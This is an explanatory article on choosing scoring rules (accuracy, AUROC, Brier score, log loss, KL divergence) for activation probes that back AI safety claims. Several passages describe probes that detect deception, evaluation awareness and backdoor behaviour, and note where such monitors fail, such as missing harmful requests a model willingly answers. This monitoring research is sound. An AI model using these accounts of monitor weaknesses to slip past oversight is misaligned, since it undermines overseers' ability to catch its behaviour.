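# Choosing scoring rules for probes that back AI safety claims

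## What is a probe, and which safety claims rest on one?

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that text. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples without changing the network. In AI safety, the property may be that a user wants help with a cyberattack, that an answer is deceptive, or that a prompt comes from a test rather than a real user. Some researchers cite probes as evidence of what a language model represents internally, and some developers run them alongside a model in use, as monitors that need little compute. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes the premise behind both uses, that a model's internal state may contain safety-relevant structure that is easier to read than to bring out through the model's behaviour.

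The evidence that a probe works is usually one number in a results table, such as accuracy or AUROC or, less often, the Brier score or log loss. These measure different things, so a probe can do well on one and badly on another. Which one to use depends on what the probe outputs and what its users want to conclude.

### From activation to probability

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer computes a vector of numbers called an activation. In a large model, each activation contains thousands of numbers.

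Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe while studying image classifiers. They fitted a separate linear classifier to the activations of each layer, to see how easily that layer's numbers separated the image categories. They also blocked the fitting from having any effect on the network, so that the probes would work like thermometers placed at many points inside it. For a property that is either present or absent, such a probe amounts to logistic regression. Write h for the activation, w for a list of weights of the same length, and b for a constant. The probe computes a weighted sum and then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

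z = w·h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the activation has only three numbers, h = (0.8, −0.5, 1.2), and training has produced w = (1.5, 2.0, 0.5) and b = −0.2. Then z = 1.2 − 1.0 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.6. z is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the property is present. The odds are therefore e^0.6, about 1.8 to 1, and p is about 0.65.

Training finds the w and b that minimise the log loss on the labelled examples. The loss on one example is −ln p if the property is present (y = 1) and −ln(1 − p) if it is absent (y = 0). Each example pushes the weights in proportion to (y − p)h, so a confident correct prediction hardly moves them, while a confident mistake moves them a lot. Alain and Bengio point out that the problem is convex, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

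Devbunova (2026) used a typical method to train probes in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, a study of whether probes can tell test prompts from ordinary use. Devbunova took the activation at the last token of each prompt in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Devbunova then standardised the activations and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, repeating the fit at ten layers.

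A probe can use only the last token or combine many tokens into one score. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested probes for flagging conversations, such as those involving medical advice, in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. It compared several ways of producing the score, including the mean over all tokens, the maximum, the last token alone, and an average with learned weights. The last token alone consistently did poorly. The methods that drew on every token did best, probably because the stakes of a conversation often depend on the whole of it.

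Some probes don't output a probability. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used the difference between the average activations in test contexts and in deployment contexts as the probe's direction, instead of fitting a logistic regression. A prompt's score is the mean dot product of its activations with that direction, which can be any positive or negative number. An output between 0 and 1 may still be a poor estimate of a probability. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to send the cases with the most uncertain probe outputs to a larger model. Because the probe was imperfectly calibrated, they picked the cases nearest the median score instead of those nearest 0.5.

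### Decisions, rankings and probabilities

A probe's output therefore offers three things to score. One is the decision it leads to once someone has set a threshold. Another is the order in which it puts the cases, from most to least suspicious. The last is the probability itself, taken at face value. Here are ten invented prompts, four of them high-stakes, with the probabilities a probe might give them:

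| Prompt | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| High-stakes? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

With the threshold at 0.5 the probe flags prompts A to E. A confusion table counts the four possible results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
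| High-stakes | 3 true positives (TP) | 1 false negative (FN) |
| Harmless | 2 false positives (FP) | 4 true negatives (TN) |

Four common measures come straight from these counts.

- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right: (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) = 7/10.
- The true-positive rate is the share of real cases that the probe flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 3/4.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 2/6.
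- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: TP / (TP + FP) = 3/5.

All four belong to one operating point, meaning one threshold together with the error rates it produces. Moving the threshold changes them:

| Threshold | Prompts flagged | Accuracy | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
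| 0.35 | 6 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.00 | 10 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The probe has the same accuracy at thresholds of 0.80 and 0.35, but it makes opposite mistakes. At 0.80 it misses half of the high-stakes prompts and raises no false alarms. At 0.35 it misses none but raises two false alarms.

The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic") shows every operating point at once. It plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. The area under it is the AUROC, which has a simple reading in terms of pairs. Draw one positive case and one negative case at random, and call their scores S⁺ and S⁻. Then

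AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

The ten prompts make 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. Prompts A and B each outscore all six harmless prompts, D outscores five and F outscores four, so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. A score unrelated to the property would have an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every probability in the table doesn't change their order, so the AUROC is still 0.875. But prompt C now gets 0.49 instead of 0.70, and a threshold of 0.5 flags two prompts instead of five. Scoring rules such as the Brier score and log loss evaluate the probabilities themselves.

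### Four kinds of claim

In the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) observed that researchers had taken good probe performance to show a representation's "quality", "readability" or "usability", often without defining these terms. Safety researchers draw four kinds of conclusions from probes: that a classifier can decode the property from the activations; that the activations predict the property better than the visible text or an untrained network does; that the model knows or believes the thing in question; and that a monitor using the probe will catch the behaviour.

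Decoding is the most modest of these. Nguyen and colleagues trained probes on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to separate test prompts from deployment prompts. The probe they chose for further work reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction in the same layer, 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length, and 0.598 for one that counted special characters. Nguyen and colleagues took the result to suggest that the model represents the distinction internally.

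Such a probe can score well without decoding the property it was trained to detect. Devbunova trained one to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat prompts of matched length, then rewrote chat prompts in the layout of a benchmark, for example as multiple-choice questions. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten prompts as evaluations, and none of the conversational test prompts, because it had learned the format. A second probe, trained on data in which format and context were no longer correlated, classified nearly all of these cases correctly, so there may also be a signal of context. However, the conversational tests all came from a single dialogue dataset, which the second probe could have learned to recognise. Devbunova used a different model and different training data from Nguyen and colleagues, so the experiment does not overturn their result, but it does show that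 a decoding claim needs test data in which the property varies while the features that usually accompany it stay fixed.

The comparison claim needs a baseline. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Possible baselines include always guessing the most common label, training the same classifier on simpler features of the text, and training it on a network with random weights. The random network can be a surprisingly strong baseline. On a standard set of handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that passing the images through untrained layers cut a linear classifier's error from 8% to 2%. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang also tested the probe itself on a task with random labels, which it could solve only by memorising. They then subtracted its accuracy on that task from its accuracy on the real one.

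The most important comparison for a safety monitor is probably with a classifier that sees only the text. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) trained such classifiers on the same examples as their harm probes and tested both on reworded prompts across 15 models. Probes that read the activation at the end of the user's instruction did about as well as classifiers using a general-purpose sentence embedding, but no better. A simple word-frequency classifier ranked harm better than Latent Guard, an existing activation monitor, in every model.

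Probes also have a limit in principle, which *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) states as a proposition. An activation is a fixed function of the input, so it cannot contain information about the property that the full input lacks. A probe therefore cannot beat every possible text classifier, but it can beat a particular one, and such a probe may be well worth having because the model has already done the heavy computation.

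Claims about knowledge or belief go further, because they concern the model and not just the information inside it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the few exact definitions of knowledge. It takes pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, and measures a model's knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. This is close to an AUROC computed separately for each question. A model has "hidden knowledge" if some score built from its internal computations ranks answers better than any score built from its observable output probabilities. With a linear probe as the internal score, the paper found an average relative gap of 40% across three models, ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model.

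Whether better ranking counts as knowing depends partly on how knowing is defined. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like. It must be accurate where one would expect the model to have true beliefs, coherent across logically related statements, uniform across subjects, and in use, meaning that it helps produce the model's behaviour. An ordinary probe score is mainly evidence of accuracy. It can't establish use, because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues note in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an activation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. To test for use, researchers remove the probe's direction from the activation, or swap it between two inputs, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it doesn't,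 that is only weak evidence against use, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

A monitoring claim requires none of this. Barez and colleagues list "evaluating alignment or safety" among the inappropriate uses of probing results, but they accept probes for early detection and triage because a filter has to find a signal of danger but does not have to explain it. They cite a probe that detected a model's hidden backdoor behaviour with an AUROC above 99%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the probes Google has put into use for cyberattack requests in its Gemini models.

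A claim that a probe can monitor a model depends on how well the probe works in practice. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%, against 55% for the best language-model classifier they tried. They concluded that the probe could serve as a first filter, but not as a standalone monitor where false alarms would directly affect users. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses with a 1% false-positive rate on unrelated chat, but still judged their probe insufficient as a robust defence.

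A monitor should also add something to the safeguards already in place. Mishra and colleagues set their probes to raise as many false alarms as the model's own refusals did. Probes that read the activations just before the reply began caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the refusals caught 32%. But the gain tracked the model's own decision to refuse, and part of it came from refusals that the researchers' string matching had missed. Such a monitor is likely to miss the harmful requests that the model is fully willing to answer, which are the most important ones to catch.

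### Gao's ladder

Gao arranges claims about activation monitors in three levels. The lowest, representation accessibility, corresponds to the decoding claim and requires a probe fixed before the test and evidence that it ranks unseen cases well. Restricted predictive value also requires a competitive baseline with access to everything visible when the probe makes its prediction, and an uncertainty estimate for the probe's advantage that treats related cases as a group. This level corresponds to the comparison claim, at least when the baseline uses visible text, but it doesn't require a comparison with an untrained network.

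Alarm-policy validity, the top level, corresponds to the monitoring claim and requires much more than the lower levels. The developer must define what counts as one alarm, because a monitor may have many chances to go off during a single task. The threshold must come from independent data. The evaluation must then include enough positive cases, check that the calibration data resemble the data the monitor is used on, and report the error rates that this threshold produced and the consequences of those errors.

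Gao applied the scheme to four settings. Monitors for high-stakes prompts and for upcoming refusals reached restricted predictive value. Two monitors for AI agents, one for agents attacked through the output of their tools and one for agents working in a web browser, reached only representation accessibility, because adding activations to a strong text-based alternative brought no reliable gain. No monitor reached the top level. The high-stakes and refusal monitors fell short partly because nobody had fixed in advance how many test cases would be enough, and partly because both were below the 80% detection rate that Gao required.

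The ladder has no level for knowledge or belief. According to Gao, a predictive gain at any level is not evidence of hidden intent, and it does not show whether acting on the alarm would help.

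## What do accuracy, the Brier score, log loss and KL divergence each reward?

A score for a probe's probabilities is useful only if better probabilities earn a better score. Weather forecasters noticed long ago that some plausible scores fail this test. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described forecasters who end up "hedging" or "playing the system", because predicting which forecast will score well is often easier than predicting the weather. Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, proposed that forecasters state probabilities and that verifiers score them by squared error. Forecasters who gave only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, would then score worse than if they had given honest probabilities.

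### Proper and strictly proper rules

Statisticians now call a rule with this feature proper. Let q be the true probability that the property is present in a case, p the probability that the probe reports, and S(p, y) the loss when the outcome is y. The expected loss is

L(p, q) = q S(p, 1) + (1 − q) S(p, 0)

The rule is proper if L(q, q) ≤ L(p, q) for every report p and true probability q, so that no report does better on average than the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses the opposite sign and treats the score as a reward. Most recent work treats it as a loss, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025).

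The true probability q is the share of cases with a given activation in which the property is present. We can speak of a probability even though each prompt either is high-stakes or isn't, because the probe's only input is the activation. Waghmare and Ziegel give a theorem showing that a rule is proper exactly when predicting this conditional probability for every input minimises the expected loss.

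Researchers fit a probe's weights by minimising a loss, and they choose among probes by comparing scores. An improper scoring rule would favour the wrong probabilities in both steps, even though the probe itself has no motive to hedge.

### The expected loss on one case

For the Brier score, S(p, y) = (p − y)², and the expected loss is

L = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term doesn't depend on the probe. The second is the excess loss from reporting p when the true probability is q. It is zero only at p = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

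For log loss, the expected loss is

L = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p) = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

where

H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

KL(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

H(q) is the entropy of the outcome, the loss that remains even when the probe reports the true probability. KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from reporting p instead of q. The derivative of L with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the loss falls until p reaches q and then rises. The divergence is therefore never negative, and log loss is also strictly proper.

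Counting errors instead of correct decisions turns accuracy into a loss. With a threshold of 0.5 and a true probability q, the expected error rate is 1 − q for any report p above 0.5 and q for any p below it. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) counts a report of exactly 0.5 as half an error. Reporting the true probability always does at least as well as any other report, so the rule is proper. But every report on the same side of 0.5 ties with it, so the rule isn't strictly proper.

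Absolute error, |p − y|, is improper, even though it looks like a gentler version of the Brier score. When y = 1 with probability q, its expected value is q + (1 − 2q)p. This is a straight line in p, so the best report is 1 whenever q is above 0.5 and 0 whenever it is below. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, sets this result as an exercise. Training a probe on absolute error would therefore train it to be overconfident.

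Here are the expected losses for several reports when the true probability is 0.7:

| Reported p | Error rate | Absolute error | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.795 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.765 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Reporting an overconfident 0.9 instead of the correct 0.7 leaves the error rate unchanged. It raises the Brier score by 0.04 and the log loss by 0.154, but lowers the absolute error.

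The table also shows how the two strictly proper rules differ. The reports 0.5 and 0.9 are equally far from 0.7, so they have the same Brier score. Under log loss, the excess is 0.082 for 0.5 and 0.154 for 0.9, because 0.9 is closer to certainty. For small errors, KL(q‖p) is approximately (p − q)²/(2q(1 − q)), so the log excess is about twice the Brier excess at q = 0.5 and about fifty times as large at q = 0.01. This difference matters a good deal when the behaviour is rare. *Who has the best probabilities* (MacKay, 2025) makes the same comparison using second derivatives, showing that the Brier penalty is uniform across the range while the log penalty grows steeply towards 0 and 1.

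### What counts as a good score?

Even a probe that reports the true probabilities has an expected Brier score and log loss above zero, unless every outcome is certain. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) makes this point about the Brier score. If the true probabilities are all near 0.5, predicting them exactly gives an expected Brier score near 0.25, about the same as answering 0.5 every time. A Brier score of 0.20 might therefore come from an excellent probe on a hard test or a bad probe on an easy one. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only on exactly the same set of cases, since otherwise the difference may come from how predictable the cases are.

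Brier scores can also use different scales. Brier's original score sums the squared errors over both classes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2. On that scale, his paper's ten example forecasts score 0.19, while always predicting the actual rain frequency of 30% scores 0.42. The usual version for binary outcomes today counts only one class, which halves these scores to 0.095 and 0.21.

A quantity calculated from a proper score can also be improper. MacKay explains that a nonlinear function of a proper score is generally improper. A prize for first place is an example, because a forecaster who is running second near the end of a tournament does best to report extreme probabilities instead of honest ones. Similarly, researchers who try many probes on a small test set and keep only the best may favor overconfident probes, which are more likely to get an unusually good score than their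 average would suggest. Skill scores, which measure improvement over a reference forecast, are also generally improper, but Gneiting and Raftery note that for the Brier skill score the benefit of hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

### When is KL divergence a separate measure?

Most probe datasets have hard labels, which mark each example as 1 or 0. A hard label is equivalent to a target distribution that puts all its probability on one class. That distribution has zero entropy, so the KL divergence from target to probe equals the log loss, and reporting both adds no information.

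Log loss and KL divergence differ when the target is itself a probability, t. In that case, log loss is usually called cross-entropy and equals H(t) + KL(t‖p). Suppose four out of five readers judge a response deceptive, and the probe outputs 0.8. The cross-entropy is 0.500 and the KL divergence is 0, so the loss comes entirely from disagreement among the readers. Both measures rank probes the same way on a fixed set of cases, because H(t) is the same for every probe. KL divergence has the advantage that zero means a perfect match.

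A KL divergence of zero shows that a probe's probability is correct only if the target t is correct. Researchers know t exactly when they generate the data, for instance by simulating outcomes from probabilities they chose. Otherwise they have to estimate it. If 60% of all possible readers would call a response deceptive, exactly four members of a five-person panel will call it deceptive about 26% of the time, which puts the estimate of t at 0.8. A probe that correctly gives 0.6 then gets a KL divergence of 0.092, entirely because the panel is small.

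KL divergence also depends on which distribution comes first. With q = 0.7 and p = 0.9, KL(q‖p) is 0.154 but KL(p‖q) is 0.116. The gap widens near 0 and 1. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of cases and the probe rules it out completely, with p = 0, then KL(q‖p) is infinite while KL(p‖q) is only 0.01. Log loss gives KL(q‖p), with the true distribution first, because it is averaged over what actually happens. Notation varies, so readers should check the formula. Gneiting and Raftery, for example, write the same divergence as d(p, q), with the forecast first. They also cite the statistician Leonard Savage's result that, for two outcomes, a proper rule can have a symmetric divergence only if that divergence is a linear function of (p − q)². Among proper rules for two outcomes, then, only the Brier score and its rescaled versions have the same divergence in both directions.

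In repeated betting, KL(q‖p) is the average growth per bet, in the logarithm of the bank, that a gambler loses by believing p when the true probability is q. MacKay considers a gambler who can bet repeatedly, at even odds, on a coin that lands heads with known probability q. The bank grows fastest in the long run if the gambler stakes a fraction 2q − 1 of it on heads each time. With q = 0.7 that is 40%, and the logarithm of the bank grows by 0.082 per bet on average. A gambler who believes the probability is 0.9 will stake 80%, and the logarithm of that bank shrinks by 0.071 per bet on average. The difference is 0.154, which equals KL(q‖p) for q = 0.7 and p = 0.9.

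The meaning of a KL divergence depends on whether the target comes from the world or from the language model's own output. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 to a group of questions for which "yes" is right 60% of the time. A probe that reports 0.9 on all of them has a KL divergence of 0 from the model's output and 0.311 from the world. It matches the model's answer probabilities exactly but is badly overconfident that "yes" is right. The model's behaviour is the right target for a monitor of upcoming refusals, such as the one Gao tested, but usually not for a probe meant to detect false statements.

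### Where the rules come from

The log score dates back at least to a 1952 paper, later reprinted as *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1992). Accounts differ over how much Brier had established two years earlier. Waghmare and Ziegel credit Brier with showing that squared error makes honest forecasts optimal. But Border, in the lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design*, finds Brier's argument hard to follow and credits Good with the first clear proof that a strictly proper rule exists.

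The general theory began with a short 1956 paper by John McCarthy. In a letter to Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that the problem was how to pay a weatherman so that he reports the probabilities he actually believes. The paper characterised all the rules that do this, called proper rules, but according to Border it gave no proof. McCarthy also mentioned an error in the case of two kinds of weather, which is the case that matters for a binary probe. Savage developed the characterisation further in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery (2007) proved a rigorous version that covers two outcomes.

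The characterisation works as a recipe. Take any convex function φ on the interval from 0 to 1, meaning a curve that never bends downwards, and define

S(p, y) = φ(y) − φ(p) − φ′(p)(y − p)

The loss is the vertical gap between the curve φ and its tangent at the reported probability p, measured at the outcome, 0 or 1. The excess expected loss is the same gap measured at the true probability q. Choosing φ(t) = t² gives the Brier score, and φ(t) = t ln t + (1 − t) ln(1 − t) gives log loss.

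The error rate comes from the larger of t and 1 − t, whose graph is two straight lines that meet at 0.5. All points on a straight segment share one tangent, so all reports on the same side of 0.5 get the same score. Accuracy is therefore proper but not strictly proper.

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules because there are infinitely many strictly convex curves. All of them give the true probabilities the best expected score, but they can rank two imperfect probes differently. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that these differences can persist even with unlimited data. Real probes are imperfect, so strict propriety narrows the choice of rule but doesn't settle it.

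### Two probes that change places

Two hypothetical probes classify the same 100 test cases, 50 positive and 50 negative, and each probe makes half its mistakes on each class. Probe A gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 on 90 cases and 0.2 on the other 10. Probe B gives it 0.99 on 92 cases and 0.01 on the other 8.

| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 92% |
| Brier score | 0.90 × 0.04 + 0.10 × 0.64 = 0.100 | 0.92 × 0.0001 + 0.08 × 0.9801 = 0.0785 |
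| Log loss | 0.90 × 0.223 + 0.10 × 1.609 = 0.362 | 0.92 × 0.010 + 0.08 × 4.605 = 0.378 |

B scores better on accuracy and the Brier score, and A scores better on log loss. Both the Brier score and log loss are strictly proper, but log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The Brier score penalizes each of B's mistakes about 1.5 times as much as each of A's, while log loss penalizes it almost 3 times as much. B's eight mistakes account for 98% of its log loss.

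Which probe is better depends on what its users do with the output. If they only flag every case above 0.5, B makes fewer mistakes. If they take 0.99 to mean a 1% chance of error, B will mislead them, because it is wrong 8% of the time. Recalibration could fix much of this, since B's decisions are good and only its confidence is wrong.

The same kind of disagreement turns up in real forecasts. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared four sets of daily solar-flare forecasts on the same test period:

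| Source of forecast | Brier score | Log loss | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 0.144 | 0.449 | 0.205 |
| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.172 | 0.515 | 0.263 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | infinite | 0.273 |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.587 | 0.275 |

The American forecasts rank first on every measure. The Korean forecasts rank third by Brier score and error rate but last by log loss, because at least one of them gave zero probability to what happened, which makes their average log loss infinite.

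### The case for log loss

One argument for log loss is that it is the ordinary statistical measure of fit. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) points out that, if outcomes are independent, the sum of a forecaster's log scores measures how likely the full set of actual outcomes was under the forecasts. Over 100 cases, the total log loss is 36.2 for probe A and 37.8 for probe B. The difference is 1.59, and e^1.59 is about 4.9, so A's probabilities made the actual set of labels nearly five times as likely as B's did. Log loss is also the training loss of a logistic-regression probe.

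A second argument is locality. A rule is local if the score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. MacKay gives the example of a football match that Brazil wins. One forecaster gave 50% to a win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss, and another gave 55%, 45% and 0%. The second put more probability on the actual result, but the first gets the better Brier score, 0.19 against 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the Brier score also depends on how the remaining probability was divided between the other two results. The second forecaster gets the better log loss, 0.60 against 0.69.

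With three or more outcomes, the log score is the only strictly proper local rule, apart from changes of scale, as Border asks students to show. The proof is short if the loss is a smooth function h of the probability given to the actual outcome. If the true probabilities are qᵢ and the reported ones are pᵢ, the expected loss is the sum of qᵢh(pᵢ), and the pᵢ must add up to 1. The minimum can lie at pᵢ = qᵢ only if qᵢh′(qᵢ) is the same for every outcome. With at least three outcomes, any two probabilities can vary while the rest take up the difference, so x h′(x) must be a constant, which means h(x) = −a ln x + b.

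This argument doesn't apply when there are only two outcomes. The probability of one fixes the probability of the other, so every rule depends only on the probability of what happened. The condition in the proof weakens to x h′(x) = (1 − x)h′(1 − x), which the Brier score, with h(x) = (1 − x)², also satisfies. MacKay says that the problem with the football forecasts disappears in the binary case. Locality is therefore a reason to use log loss only when a probe sorts prompts into more than two categories.

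Even with several categories, locality isn't always desirable. Gneiting and Raftery call the argument for it debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have proposed rules that take distance into account. Users of a probe that grades harm as low, medium or high may want a rule that penalizes a near miss less than a gross error, and a local rule can't do that.

A related argument does hold in the binary case. Suppose a probe judges two independent prompts. We can score the judgements separately and add the results, or score the pair as a single event with four possible outcomes. Log loss gives the same total either way, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. MacKay describes the log score as the only one with this consistency. The property is useful for accumulating evidence over the turns of a conversation, but real turns are seldom independent, so the probe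 would usually need conditional probabilities.

*The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2004) argues that the Brier score can favor a forecast that wrongly rules out an event. If an event has a true probability of 0.1, a constant forecast of 0 has an expected Brier score of 0.100, which is lower, and therefore better, than the 0.1125 for a constant forecast of 0.25. Jewson finds this perverse because a forecast of 0 calls the event impossible when it happens one time in ten, while 0.25 is only somewhat too high. Log loss reverses the order, with an infinite expected loss for 0 and 0.398 for 0.25.

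The example shows a real difference between the rules but does not violate propriety, since the true value, 0.1, would have a better expected score than both forecasts under either rule. A defender of the Brier score can reply that 0 is closer to 0.1 than 0.25 is, and that this closeness may matter most for some decisions. Jewson also overstates the case by saying that the likelihood favours 0.25 in every sample. The forecast of 0 has a perfect log loss if the event never occurs in the sample, which happens 35% of the time with ten cases.

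### The case against log loss

The usual objection is that a single case can decide the result. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* lists the infinite penalty for a certain but wrong forecast among the features that make log loss unsuitable for a practical training system. The penalty causes trouble well before it becomes infinite. Suppose probe B still makes the same 92 correct and 8 incorrect decisions but states them with a different level of confidence:

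| Probability given to the chosen class | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.0772 | 0.332 |
| 0.99 | 0.0785 | 0.378 |
| 0.999 | 0.0798 | 0.554 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0800 | 0.737 |
| 1 | 0.0800 | infinite |

The Brier score hardly changes, but the log loss more than doubles between the first row and the fourth. At 0.98 confidence, probe B's log loss is lower than probe A's 0.362, so the ranking of A and B by log loss depends on whether B's confidence is 98% or 99%.

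To avoid infinities, evaluation code often clips probabilities to between ε and 1 − ε, where ε is a small number. The choice of ε can then determine the score. If B reported 1 for its chosen class every time, its log loss would be 1.29 with ε = 10⁻⁷ and 2.76 with ε = 10⁻¹⁵. Clipping the original two probes' probabilities at ε = 0.02 would leave A's log loss unchanged but lower B's to 0.332, so B would then have the lower loss. Clipped log loss is also not strictly proper, because all reports beyond the same limit get the same score.

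For a logistic probe, computing the loss directly from the log-odds z is better than clipping. The logistic formula never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, but standard double-precision arithmetic rounds p to 1 once z exceeds about 37. Working from z avoids this rounding. For a negative case the loss is ln(1 + e^z), which is almost equal to z when z is large, so a mistake at z = 40 gives a loss of about 40 nats. This removes the infinity and the arbitrary ε, but a few extreme scores can still dominate the average.

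How heavily to penalise confident errors is a question of values. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who objected that log loss treats small differences between small probabilities as very serious and a wrong forecast of zero as "an unforgivable sin". MacKay defends the infinite penalty for such a forecast in some circumstances, since a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome goes bankrupt. He also mentions the old advice never to give a probability of exactly 0 or 1. A safety team might side with MacKay if an output near zero means that nobody will look at the case again, and with Selten if the output only puts cases in a queue for review.

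Wrong labels strengthen the objection. Suppose a probe correctly gives a deceptive response a 0.9999 probability of being deceptive, but an annotator has marked it as honest. In a test set of 100 cases, that single label adds 0.092 to the mean log loss, a quarter of probe A's score, but only 0.01 to the mean Brier score. Log loss is still proper for predicting the recorded labels, and a probe that predicted them well would allow for the annotators' mistakes, but most safety claims are about deception rather than annotators' labels. When a probe's log loss is surprisingly high, it is worth reading the few cases that contribute most to it before concluding anything about the probe.

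## Which costs of error does each score assume?

A monitor's probabilities matter because people act on them, for instance by sending a conversation to a human reviewer. Every proper score is a weighted average of the losses from such decisions, and the weights reflect how much worse a miss might be than a false alarm. The Brier score and log loss ranked probes A and B differently because they use different weights.

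### The price of a miss

The usual cost model comes from weather warnings. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace it to a 1922 paper by Angstrom. Acting on a warning costs C, whether or not the danger is real. Failing to act on a real danger costs L, which is more than C. Even someone with perfect foresight would pay C for each real danger, so bad predictions cost only the excess over that: C for a false alarm and L − C for a miss. Dividing by L and writing c = C/L gives these losses:

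| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Property present | 0 | 1 − c |
| Property absent | c | 0 |

If the property is present with probability p, flagging the case has an expected loss of c(1 − p) and not flagging it has an expected loss of (1 − c)p. Flagging has the lower expected loss whenever p is above c. So c is also the best threshold, provided the probe is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match the observed frequencies.

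The ratio (1 − c)/c is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. The two are equally bad at c = 0.5, but a miss is 9 times as bad at c = 0.1 and 99 times as bad at c = 0.01. If a human review costs $5 and missing a harmful conversation costs $500, then c is 0.01, and reviewers should see every conversation with at least a 1% chance of being harmful. If a second AI model can check a conversation for one cent, c for that check is 0.00002, so the same harm can have a different c for each response.

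The model assumes that acting costs the same whether or not the danger is real. This is roughly true of a review but not of suspending an account, which does much more damage if the user is innocent. Flores and colleagues note that the table can still describe such a case, but that comparisons across different values of c are then no longer valid.

### From decisions to scores

Take one case, for which a probe reports p, and let c vary. If the property is absent, a user with c at or below p raises a false alarm and loses c. If it is present, a user with c above p misses it and loses 1 − c. Averaging over all values of c from 0 to 1 with equal weight gives

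absent: ∫₀ᵖ c dc = p²/2

present: ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²/2

This is half the Brier score. Weighting each c by 1/(c(1 − c)) instead gives

absent: ∫₀ᵖ dc/(1 − c) = −ln(1 − p)

present: ∫ₚ¹ dc/c = −ln p

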